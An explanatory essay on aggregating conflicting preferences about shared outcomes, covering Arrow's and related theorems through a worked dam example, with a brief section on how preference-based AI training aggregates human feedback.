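# Conflicting preferences about a shared world: aggregating them, and resolving conflict by changing beliefs or tastes

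## What it means to disagree about a shared world

People who share a valley, a legal system or a climate often rank the options for it differently, but they all have to live with whichever option comes about. Social choice theory studies how a group can get from its members' differing views to one decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France with their work on voting, and it took off in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Decision theory describes what one person's preference consists of. Ethics covers which preferences a group ought to heed and whether anyone may try to change them.

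### Shared outcomes and private ones

People can have different preferences without being in conflict. If one guest wants soup and another wants salad, the cook can make both. But a shared outcome, such as a dam, a law or a climate, is the same for everyone, so one person cannot have it while another goes without it.

Economists have a closely related idea, the public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition, that a good is public if it is both non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves as much for the rest) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from it). If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefitting. National defence is the textbook case, while food, clothes and flats are private goods. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* notes that a person's enjoyment of a public good can be positive or negative, so the word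 "good" is a little misleading. For example, someone who hates the new streetlight outside their bedroom window still gets its light.

The formal theory does not make this distinction at the outset. Hammond, in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, describes social choice as the selection of one social state from the feasible ones, and a complete list of who eats what also counts as a social state. Unlike a dam, though, the list has a separate entry for each guest, so the cook can change one guest's meal without changing anyone else's.

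### What a preference consists of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. To prefer X to Y is to rank X above Y, which is different from X being better in some impersonal sense. People also rank things in one respect at a time. A resident may favour a dam for its electricity and oppose it for its effect on the river. The resident's ranking after weighing all these considerations is a preference all things considered, and conflicts about what a group should do are conflicts between preferences of this kind.

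Theorists usually assume that such a ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if the person can compare any two options, even if only to rank them equally. It is transitive if a person who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. Real people's rankings do not always meet these conditions. As an example of incompleteness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

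When an option's outcome is uncertain, a preference combines belief and taste. Belief consists of the probabilities a person gives to the possible states of the world, and taste is how much the person values each outcome. Theorists represent taste with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the person values more. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use "taste" broadly, to include moral and political values as well as likings. Other writers use it only for likings, such as a liking for wine over beer.

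The modern theory starts from preferences and constructs utility numbers to represent them, so utility in this sense is not an amount of pleasure. Earlier economists did think of it that way, and derived preferences from it by assuming that people preferred whatever gave them more pleasure.

Expected utility puts the two ingredients together. In the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, an option is an act, that is, a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. For an act *a*, take each state *s*, multiply its probability P(*s*) by the utility of what the act would bring about in it, U(*a*(*s*)), and add up the products:

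EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*(*s*))

A person who satisfies Savage's axioms prefers the act with the higher total.

### Three residents and a dam

Ada, Ben and Cara live on a river and must decide whether to build a dam. They do not know whether the fish would survive it. Each of them values the current situation, with no dam, at 0. Their other values are as follows, where *p* is the probability a resident assigns to the fish dying if they build the dam.

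| | Dam, fish survive | Dam, fish die | No dam | Expected utility of the dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 − 4*p* |
| Ben | 4 | −6 | 0 | 4 − 10*p* |
| Cara | −3 | −8 | 0 | −3 − 5*p* |

Ada's total ranges from 6, if she is sure the fish will live, to 2, if she is sure they will die. It is always positive, so she favors the dam whatever she believes about the fish. Cara's total ranges from −3 to −8, so she opposes the dam whatever she believes about them.

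Ben is the one whose answer depends on biology. For him the dam is worth 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −6 with probability *p*:

4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 4 − 10*p*

This is above 0 only if *p* is below 0.4, so he supports the dam at *p* = 0.3, where it is worth 1 to him, and opposes it at *p* = 0.5, where it is worth −1.

So a change in Ben's belief would be enough to end his conflict with Ada over the dam. If he accepted good news about the fish, he would support the dam without any change in what he cares about. No news about the fish can end Cara's conflict with Ada, because ending that conflict would take a change in taste. Ada and Ben can disagree even if they have the same beliefs. If both put the chance at 0.6, the dam is worth 3.6 to Ada and −2 to Ben, so she supports it and he opposes it.

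Gilboa and colleagues think that much of the divergence in people's opinions comes from beliefs because, in their view, everyone wants peace and prosperity but people disagree about how to achieve them. They make this remark in an introduction and offer no measurement to support it. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) allows people to differ in both beliefs and tastes. It uses the example of a survey of experts on the future impact of artificial intelligence, who make conflicting predictions partly because the technology works as a black box.

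Savage's axioms fix a person's probabilities exactly, but they don't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten, for example, leaves his threshold at 0.4. So Ada's 6 and Ben's 4 do not by themselves show that Ada wants the dam more than Ben does. Comparing them requires putting the two scales into a common unit, and Arrow held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning.

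The other caution is that people often lack a single precise set of probabilities and think several plausible, as Nakamura (2025) points out in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. If Ben thinks that anything from 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable, the dam is worth something between 1 and −2 to him, and expected utility alone does not determine whether he is for or against it.

### From three rankings to one decision

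A profile is the list of all the members' preferences. If Ben puts the chance of the fish dying at 0.3, the valley's profile is that Ada and Ben prefer the dam to no dam, and Cara prefers no dam to the dam. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a group ranking or a group choice. For this profile, majority rule returns the dam. A dictatorship of Cara is formally an aggregation rule too, and it returns no dam, whatever Ada and Ben prefer.

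Leaving indifference aside, three people and two options make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible profiles. A rule assigns one of three results (dam, no dam or a tie) to each profile, so even a group this small has 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible rules. Most of them are absurd, and theorists narrow them down by stating conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. But Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet some modest-looking conditions all at once.

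A rule of this kind uses only rankings, so Ben's 0.3 affects the majority vote only by determining which side he takes. If he settled on 0.5 instead, the majority would swing from two to one for the dam to two to one against, and the new rankings would not show that a changed opinion about fish was the cause.

### Neither a vote nor a person's welfare

People don't always vote for what they prefer. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a candidate X whom the voters elect unanimously. Some of them may have preferred one of the two rivals and voted for X for strategic reasons, and X may even have been the last choice of a few. A vote is an action, and in politics it is a proposal about what everyone should do. In the valley, Cara might vote for the dam because Ada has promised to back her on a new road, even though Cara would still prefer the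 river without a dam.

Some economists do not accept the distinction. In 1938 Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference in terms of choice and dropping talk of mental states, and some theorists still regard preferences as nothing more than patterns in what people choose. The simple version of this view has difficulty explaining some everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is also an orange. An observer who equated choice with preference would conclude that the orange had reversed her view of apples. The conflict over the dam is also difficult for this view because Ben's single "no" fits many combinations of belief and taste. To separate them, an observer would need to see many more of his choices, including bets on the fish, or ask him.

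A person's preferences can also differ from that person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes. The economist J. de V. Graaff equated the two by definition in 1957, when he declared a person's welfare map identical with the preference map. Mongin finds this extraordinary and gives a persuasive counterexample, in which a smoker prefers to go on smoking though stopping would be better for them overall, even allowing for the frustrated craving. Preferences can also concern things outside a person's own life. Cara may oppose the dam for the sake of a river she never visits, though the cheap electricity would make her own life more comfortable. Sen argued in 1977 that concern for others, for justice or for tradition influences what people choose, which makes it difficult to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

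One of the rival views of welfare identifies it with getting what one wishes for. Even its defenders usually filter or refine the wishes first, to deal with misinformed or malicious ones, rather than rely on raw preferences.

This limits what agreement can show. Economists often claim that opening a new market raises overall welfare. Mongin would have them claim only that everyone, if asked to compare the two, would prefer the economy with the market to the one without it. Similarly, if Cara changed her mind and all three residents preferred the dam, their agreement would show only what they prefer. The dam might still change the valley in ways none of them had considered.

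### Three responses to conflict

Suppose Ben puts the chance of the fish dying at 0.5, so he and Cara are against the dam and Ada is for it. One response is to take these preferences as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common ways of handling conflict, and four of them do this. The group can convert everything into a single unit, such as money in a cost-benefit analysis, and add it up. It can go by the majority. It can treat opposed preferences as cancelling out, in which case Ada and Cara's disagreement is enough by itself to make the dam and no dam a tie. Or it can weigh the considerations intuitively, as people often do in practice, with some loss of consistency. All four leave everyone's preferences unchanged, so if the group has to choose, someone won't get what they want.

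A second response is to give each person a different outcome. The cook does this with soup and salad. It is much harder with a dam, though it may sometimes be possible. Cara, for example, might move to a valley without one.

The third response, which is fifth on the encyclopedia's list, is to change at least one of the conflicting preferences. Negotiators do this when discussion brings their preferences closer together, and the Delphi method is a systematic procedure for reducing differences between people's preferences. A preference depends on both beliefs and tastes, so a change in either can change it. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may lose the preference for fluoride toothpaste. Someone who tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another has changed tastes without learning anything new about either brand.

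Ben could come to agree in either way. Evidence might lower his estimate from 0.5 to 0.3, which would make the dam worth 4 − 3 = 1 to him. Or he might come to care less about the fish, so that their death counted as −2 for him instead of −6. With his estimate still at 0.5, the dam would be worth half of 4 plus half of −2, which is also 1. Either way, he ends up on Ada's side by the same margin. An aggregation rule gives the same result in both cases, yet most people would want to know which had happened and who had brought it about. Cara can be brought to agree only in the second way, by changing what she values.

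Changing a person's preference is different from counting another preference in its place. Some philosophers hold that we should count a person's idealised preference, the one they would have after thorough deliberation, with full information and no errors of reasoning. Suppose a planner has good evidence that the chance of the fish dying is only 0.1. At that probability the dam is worth 3 to Ben, and the planner, confident that Ben would accept the evidence if he saw it, counts him as a supporter. But Ben has not seen the evidence. He still opposes the dam as much as he did before, and if it is built he will live beside something he did not want.

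## Aggregating preferences as they stand

Suppose engineers offer the valley two designs, a large dam and a small one, so the residents now have three options. Ada wants as much electricity as she can get. Ben likes the small dam best but would rather have no dam than the large one. Cara wants to leave the river alone, but if the valley has to lose it, she would rather have the large dam because people would at least get more power in return.

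| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | large | small | none |
| Ben | small | none | large |
| Cara | none | large | small |

Each of these rankings is complete and transitive. But Ada and Cara prefer the large dam to the small one, Ada and Ben prefer the small one to none, and Ben and Cara prefer none to the large one. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so whatever the residents pick, two of the three would rather have something else. Condorcet described this problem, the paradox of voting, in 1785.

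Because the residents' majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind. If the residents vote first on the small dam against no dam, the small dam wins and then loses to the large one. If they start with the large dam against the small one, the large dam wins and then loses to no dam. If they start with no dam against the large dam, no dam wins and then loses to the small one.

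Cycles are fairly rare in a group this small. Without ties, three people can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 6%) produce a cycle. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as the number of people and options grows. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much less likely.

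### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his five conditions in their modern form.

The first is unrestricted domain, which requires the rule to give a result for every possible profile. Arrow's reason was that a group picks its rule before it knows what its members will want. The condition is less compelling when people know some preferences won't arise. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, the rule doesn't need to handle someone who wants a smaller slice.

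Social ordering requires the result to be a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. Pairwise majority voting fails this condition. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow was demanding from a group a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later gave a different reason for the condition, which was that a transitive ranking keeps the outcome from depending on the path the group takes to reach it, as the outcome depended on the chair's agenda in the earlier example.

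The third condition is the Pareto principle, in a weak form: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group must too. Arrow thought nobody could object to this unless they wanted to deny people what they want as a matter of policy. (Unanimity is less convincing when it rests on opposed beliefs, which a later section discusses.)

Non-dictatorship rules out a person whose strict preferences become the group's preferences in every profile, whatever the others want.

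The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most disputed. It requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two. So if members change their minds about having no dam, but not about whether they prefer the large dam to the small one, the group's ranking of the two dams should stay the same. Arrow's example was a candidate who dies after the poll, whose presence on the ballots should not affect the choice among the survivors. The example doesn't fit the condition very well, because the death changes which candidates are available but not anyone's preferences, whereas the condition compares different profiles of preferences. Gerry Mackie has a more basic objection. In the American election of 2000, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush as a group, but it is much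 less obvious that their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, should have been irrelevant too.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions.

The cycle shows why. Suppose Ada and Ben can decide the group's ranking against Cara whenever they agree. In the profile above, they both rank small over none, so the group must as well. Only Ada prefers large to none, so if the group ranks large over none, Ada has won against both of the others. Otherwise, the group ranks none at least as high as large. Because it also ranks small above none, it must rank small above large by transitivity. Only Ben prefers small to large, so he has won against both of the others.

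Either way, one person gets their way against everyone else on some pair, and independence guarantees the same result whenever the three people are divided the same way on that pair. Suppose Ada gets her way on large against none, and that she ranks large first, none second and small third, while Ben and Cara both put none at the top. The group ranks large over none because Ada does, and none over small because everyone does, so it must rank large over small. That holds however Ben and Cara rank the two dams, so Ada gets her way on that pair too. A few more steps of this kind show that she gets her way on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

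The argument started from the assumption that Ada and Ben had joint power. It can start instead from the whole group, since the Pareto principle lets everyone together decide between any two options. The same reasoning then shows that some smaller set can decide, then a smaller one still, until one person can decide alone.

### Misreported preferences

Arrow's theorem assumes the rule receives people's real rankings. In practice it receives what they report, and they may have a reason to lie.

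Under the Borda count, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. With four candidates, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, then two, then one. Suppose one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points to A's 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. If the first voter falsely puts B last, B drops to 9 and A wins. When someone raised this problem with Borda, he is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was for honest people.

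Other rules have the same weakness. Gibbard proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975. The theorem covers rules that don't use chance, accept every profile, always choose exactly one winner, and let each of at least three options win in some profile. Any such rule either has a dictator or can be manipulated, meaning that in at least one profile somebody gets a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Majority voting between two options can't be manipulated because a false vote can only help the option the voter opposes.

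The theorem doesn't show how often people can gain by lying. They would usually need to know a lot about other people's votes, and for some rules, working out how to lie successfully is computationally intractable in the worst case. Some strategic voting is fairly harmless. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees defend the Nader supporters who voted for Gore, since they did prefer him to Bush.

### Weaker conditions and richer ballots

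Giving up part of social ordering, one of Arrow's conditions, doesn't help much. A rule can meet the other four conditions if only the group's strict preferences, and not its ties, have to be transitive. But Gibbard showed in 1969 that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a set of people who decide for the group when they agree and can each block a strict group preference when they don't. If everyone is in the oligarchy, Cara's opposition alone makes any dam tie with no dam, and the residents are no closer to a decision.

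Most familiar voting methods give up independence instead. The Borda count does, because moving B down one ballot reversed the group's ranking of A and B, even though no voter had reversed theirs. There are many such methods, and they disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

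| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

With two points for a first place and one for a second, the Borda count elects C by 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers those ballots, so A beats B by 12 to 11. A method called ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities. They form a cycle here, so it drops the narrowest, A's one-vote win over B, and elects B. These three reasonable methods each produce a different winner, so a group that gives up independence has to choose a method on other grounds, ideally before anyone knows whom it will favour.

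Ballots can also record more than a ranking. If people grade the options, say from excellent to terrible, the group can rank the options by their median grade. With an odd number of voters, this method meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had left this possibility out. But the method only works if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings do, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

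### Single-peaked preferences

The valley's cycle depended on Cara putting the small dam last. Suppose instead that she wants as little dam as possible, so she ranks no dam first, the small dam second and the large dam third. Then the small dam beats the large dam with the votes of Ben and Cara, and it beats no dam with the votes of Ada and Ben, so there is no cycle.

The new profile is single-peaked, meaning that the options can be put in a line (here none, small, large) so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. People can have different favourites as long as the same line works for everyone. For example, a libertarian and a socialist can disagree completely about the best tax rate while both disliking rates more the further they are from their own favourite.

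Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and a single-peaked profile, pairwise majority voting always gives a proper ranking, and the winner is the median voter's favourite. That option wins because the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right prefer it to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to options on its right.

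A rule that picks the median favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie. Ada's favourite, the large dam, is at one end, so she can move the median only by claiming a favourite on the other side of it, which moves the result away from what she wants. Restricting preferences can therefore avoid both Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Choosing the median works reliably only if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no arrangement of the options makes the original cycle single-peaked. Each of the three options is somebody's last choice, so whichever one goes in the middle, somebody likes it less than the options on both sides. A dispute about both the size of the dam and who should pay for it may not fit on a line either. Discussion may bring people's preferences closer to a common line,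 but then the group is no longer taking preferences as they stand. The median also ignores how much people care. Ben's favourite wins even if he barely minds which option they choose and both of his neighbours mind a great deal.

### Adding utilities

To take account of how much people care, the group could add up their utilities. Go back to the original choice between one dam and no dam, which each resident values at 0. If all three agree on the probability *p* that the fish die, the dam's expected utilities are:

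| | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Ben | 2 | −4 |
| Cara | −4 | −7 |
| Sum | 3.2 | −8.2 |

The total is 7 − 19*p*, which is positive, and so in favour of the dam, when *p* is below about 0.37. It is 3.2 when *p* is 0.2, and −8.2, heavily against the dam, when *p* is 0.8.

But why add the numbers, when the group could multiply them or look only at the lowest? Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave an answer based on how people treat risk. Suppose everyone agrees on the probabilities and ranks risky options by expected utility. Suppose the group's ranking works this way too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Harsanyi's theorem is that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to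 the ranking:

W = *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂ + … + *w*ₙUₙ + constant

If the group also prefers one option to another whenever it is better for some people and worse for none, the weights can all be positive.

The proof uses the indifference condition to show that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. If a fair coin toss decides whether to build the dam, each resident's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and the group's must be halfway between its own two values. The same applies to any other odds. So whenever the members' utilities move along a straight line, the group's utility does too, and a function that behaves like this is a weighted sum plus a constant, not a product.

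The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The forum essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares this to an election in which everyone votes but some votes count for more. Harsanyi thought rationality would make the weights equal. He imagined someone choosing for the group with an equal chance of becoming any member. That person's expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities. But to calculate it, they would have to put being Ada and being Cara on the same scale, which Arrow thought made no sense. Critics including Amartya Sen also questioned whether numbers derived from choices about risk measure how well off people are.

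The group's decision can depend on how each person's utilities are scaled. Doubling all of Cara's utilities changes none of her own choices, but at *p* = 0.2 it turns her −4 into −8 and the group's total from 3.2 into −0.8. The group then rejects the dam, though nobody's beliefs or preferences have changed. Sen proved in 1970 that replacing rankings with utilities does not avoid Arrow's theorem unless the utilities can be compared between people.

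One common suggestion is to rescale utilities so that each person's best outcome is one unit above their worst. That means dividing Ada's utilities by 6, Ben's by 10 and Cara's by 8. At *p* = 0.4, the original utilities give 4.4 + 0 − 5 = −0.6, which is against the dam. The rescaled ones give about 0.73 + 0 − 0.63, or roughly 0.11, which is for it. Rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes, and people plainly differ in that, so it is less neutral than it sounds.

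People routinely compare each other's gains and losses in everyday life. Ng defends this practice on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. This increase might serve as a common unit of happiness. But the utilities in the dam example represent preferences, so a unit of happiness would not put them on a common scale.

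Adding utilities requires comparing people's gains and losses, while maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst-off person is best off, requires comparing their levels of utility. If the residents all start at 0, maximin rules out the dam at *p* = 0.2 because it leaves Cara at −4. If Cara starts at 10 and the others at 0, the dam leaves her at 6, Ada at 5.2 and Ben at 2. The worst-off person then has 2 with the dam and 0 without it, so maximin picks the dam. Adding utilities favors the dam in both cases, because Cara's extra 10 units raise the total equally with or without it.

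### Bargains and lotteries

John Nash found a way to use utilities without comparing them between people. In his 1950 model of bargaining, people look for an agreement that everyone prefers to a fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree. He required that no other possible agreement be better for everyone, that people in symmetrical positions be treated alike, and that the chosen agreement stay the same when anyone's utilities are rescaled or other possible agreements are removed. The only solution that meets these conditions is the agreement with the largest product of everyone's gains over the fallback.

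Take *p* = 0.2 again, with no dam as the fallback. Cara loses from the dam, so she refuses and it isn't built. But suppose Ada can pay her, and that a payment that takes *t* units from Ada on her scale gives Cara *t* units on hers. Ben's gain is fixed at 2, so the product of the three gains is 2(5.2 − *t*)(*t* − 4), which is largest at *t* = 4.6. Ada and Cara each end up 0.6 above the fallback. Doubling Cara's scale would double every product and leave the payment unchanged.

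The weakness of bargaining is that the result depends on what happens if there is no deal. If that fallback is unfair, the bargain probably will be too. Suppose the law lets the dam go ahead unless the residents agree to stop it. Cara then has to pay Ada to stop it, but stopping it is worth only 4 to Cara and costs Ada 5.2, so they can't make a deal. The dam is built and Cara gets nothing.

A group can remove the incentive to lie about preferences by drawing a name at random and doing whatever that person most wants. Under this rule, called random dictatorship, a person's report matters only when their own name is drawn, so nobody can gain by misreporting. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) proved that if a lottery rule gives nobody a reason to lie and never picks an outcome that everyone likes less than some other, it must work this way. The chances of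 being drawn may differ from person to person.

Such rules are bad at selecting compromises. Suppose Ada values the large dam at 10, the small one at 9 and no dam at 0, while Cara values no dam at 10, the small one at 9 and the large one at 0. Drawing one of their names at random gives each an expected utility of 5. Both would rather have the small dam for certain, but the draw never selects it because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard also showed that if a lottery rule must, in addition, never leave everyone worse off than another option would, one person must always decide.

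### What the losers can accept

None of these rules gives everyone what they want, but one reason for the people who lose to accept the result is that the rule treated them equally. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. It gives a result, which may be a tie, for every combination of votes. Its result doesn't depend on who cast which vote (anonymity), and it treats the two options alike (neutrality). If an option is winning or tied and some voters switch towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

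The proof is short. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Neutrality makes an even split a tie. Positive responsiveness then gives the win to whichever side has more than half. A group that wants another rule can use the theorem to see which condition it would give up. Weighted votes violate anonymity. Requiring two thirds to change the status quo violates neutrality, though favoring one outcome may be justified, as when a jury presumes the defendant innocent.

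The losers may still object that they had more at stake. At *p* = 0.39 the dam is worth 4.44 to Ada, 0.1 to Ben and −4.95 to Cara. It wins by two votes to one, although Ben hardly cares and its total value is −0.41. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that weighting each vote by what the voter stands to gain or lose maximises total utility. With these weights, Cara would outvote Ada and Ben. But setting them requires comparing stakes between people, and if the group asks people to state their own stakes, everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

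Losing is easier to accept when it doesn't happen every time. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that votes on several issues usually produce several overlapping majorities, and quite likely no single majority that agrees on everything. Cara may lose on the dam and win on the road. But if the same 60% of voters vote together on every issue, the other 40% never win anything, even though each vote meets all of May's conditions. Random dictatorship would give that minority its way about 40% of the time. Vetoes and supermajority rules can also protect it, but only when it wants to keep things as they are.

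Another approach is to require support from more than one side. Community Notes lets users of a social media platform write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, describes the model behind it. The model estimates how much of each rating comes from ideological agreement between the rater and the note, and how much comes from the note itself. A note is shown only if the part from the note itself is high enough, so the largest faction can't get a note shown alone. But a correct note that one side strongly dislikes may never appear.

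People also need to know which rule they lost under, and in AI training that can be hard to tell. To train a language model, developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer, fit a reward model to the answers, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This method assumes that everyone's answers reflect one true reward function. Conitzer and colleagues argue that when people disagree, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences in an opaque or flawed way. They want developers to choose the rule deliberately, and they suggest that on controversial questions, choosing a response by lottery might be fairer than always giving the same one. *Aggregation*, as it stood in June 2026, identifies a hidden rule in direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model. Under ideal conditions, this method favours responses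 according to a version of the Borda count, which measures how often each would beat an alternative drawn from the original model. In practice the result also depends on which pairs developers show and who judges them, so it may not match any simple voting rule. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish aligning a system with its operator's goals from aligning it with the goals of everyone it affects. They think the second cannot be fully achieved, and that in practice society can give AI systems only a partial ranking of outcomes.

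The rule settles only what the group will do, even when everyone knows it and thinks it fair. Suppose Cara loses the vote on the dam and accepts that the others have a right to build it. She still prefers the river as it is, because accepting the vote gives her no new information about the fish and no reason to care about them less. She can consistently pay her share of the costs and campaign to have the dam removed. If the residents vote again next year, the conflict will still be there unless somebody's beliefs or tastes have changed.

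## Giving people separate outcomes, and preferences about other people's lives

The residents would have nothing to vote on if each of them could have a different outcome, as the cook's guests did with their soup and salad. Liberal states handle many disagreements this way, by letting each person choose their own religion and what to read. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) cites John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) as the classic statement of this principle. Mill held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and never just for the person's own good.

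A dam is too big to fall within anyone's private sphere, but each valley could make its own rule about dams, and people who disliked the rule could move. How much this helps Cara depends on what she minds about the dam. When the chance of the fish dying was 0.2, the dam was worth −4 to her. Suppose 3 of those 4 units come from living beside it, 1 comes from the loss of the river itself, which she would mind wherever she lived, and moving is worth −2 to her. She is at −4 if she stays and −3 if she leaves, so she leaves, though she is still worse off than before the dam. If moving were worth −4 to her, she would stay, and the right to leave would not help her. To leave, she also needs another valley that has kept its river and will let her in.

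Moving resolves Cara's complaint about her own surroundings, but not her concern for a river she no longer sees. Many people have similar preferences about how their neighbours live, and these cause trouble even in matters that look entirely private.

### One book and two readers

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives the standard demonstration. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and either a prude or a lewd man might read it. The prude would rather nobody read it, but he would sooner read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would get even more pleasure from the prude's discomfort at reading it.

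| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | prude reads it | lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | prude reads it | lewd reader reads it | nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the final say between two outcomes that differ only in what he reads. The lewd reader would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so the group must rank "lewd reader reads it" above "nobody reads it". The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so the group must rank "nobody reads it" above "prude reads it". But both men would rather have the prude read it than have the lewd reader read it, so by the Pareto principle the group must rank "prude reads it" above "lewd reader reads it". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the group picks, one of the other two ranks above it.

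Sen's theorem generalises the example. No rule can accept every profile, obey the Pareto principle and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) calls this last condition "a very minimal demand for liberty". He also requires only that the group have an option that no other option beats, whereas Arrow required a complete and transitive ranking.

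The circle arises only if both men care more about the other's reading than about their own. If the prude minded reading the book himself more than he minded the lewd reader having it, he would rank "prude reads it" last. The two men would then disagree about every pair of outcomes, so the Pareto principle would not apply, and the lewd reader would get the book.

He also gets the book in the original example if each man decides for himself. Both would have preferred the prude to read it, so letting people decide private matters for themselves can produce a result that everyone involved likes less than another available one. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is not acceptable as a universal rule. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whose work Chang's article answers, draw nearly the opposite lesson from conflicts like this one. They think that any standard of fairness that depends on anything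 besides people's utilities will sometimes make everybody worse off, and that this is a reason to give such standards no weight.

### Trading the right away

Allan Gibbard blamed Sen's definition of a right, which doesn't let the two men give up their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes Gibbard's 1974 alternative as a system of alienable rights, which their holders can waive. The prude can then promise to read the book in return for the lewd reader's promise not to, and both get an outcome they prefer.

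Gibbard thought it might be too paternalistic to stop people from making a bargain they all want. Chang agrees, and cites Russell Hardin's remark that Sen was "transparently wrong" to call the result illiberal, because the right to make contracts is one of the most important rights liberals defend.

It is harder to see why the two men would keep their promises. Suppose the prude loses 1 unit if he reads the book and 2 if the lewd reader does, while the lewd reader gains 1 if he reads it and 2 if the prude does. The deal moves the prude from −2 to −1 and the lewd reader from 1 to 2. But the prude could get 0 by only pretending to read the book, and the lewd reader could get 3 by secretly reading another copy. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a blog post, points out that the state would have to enforce the agreement as a contract. An official might have to make one man read a novel,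 or punish the other for opening one at home. The post concludes that the law can't just administer private bargains and has to involve some value judgements.

Chang replies that these problems concern feasibility and don't show that the trade would be bad if it could happen, and Sen concedes this. That is a fair answer to the question of how to rank the three outcomes. But whoever enforces the deal must be able to check what people read in private, and the prude and the lewd reader might both prefer the swap yet not want to live under a state with that power.

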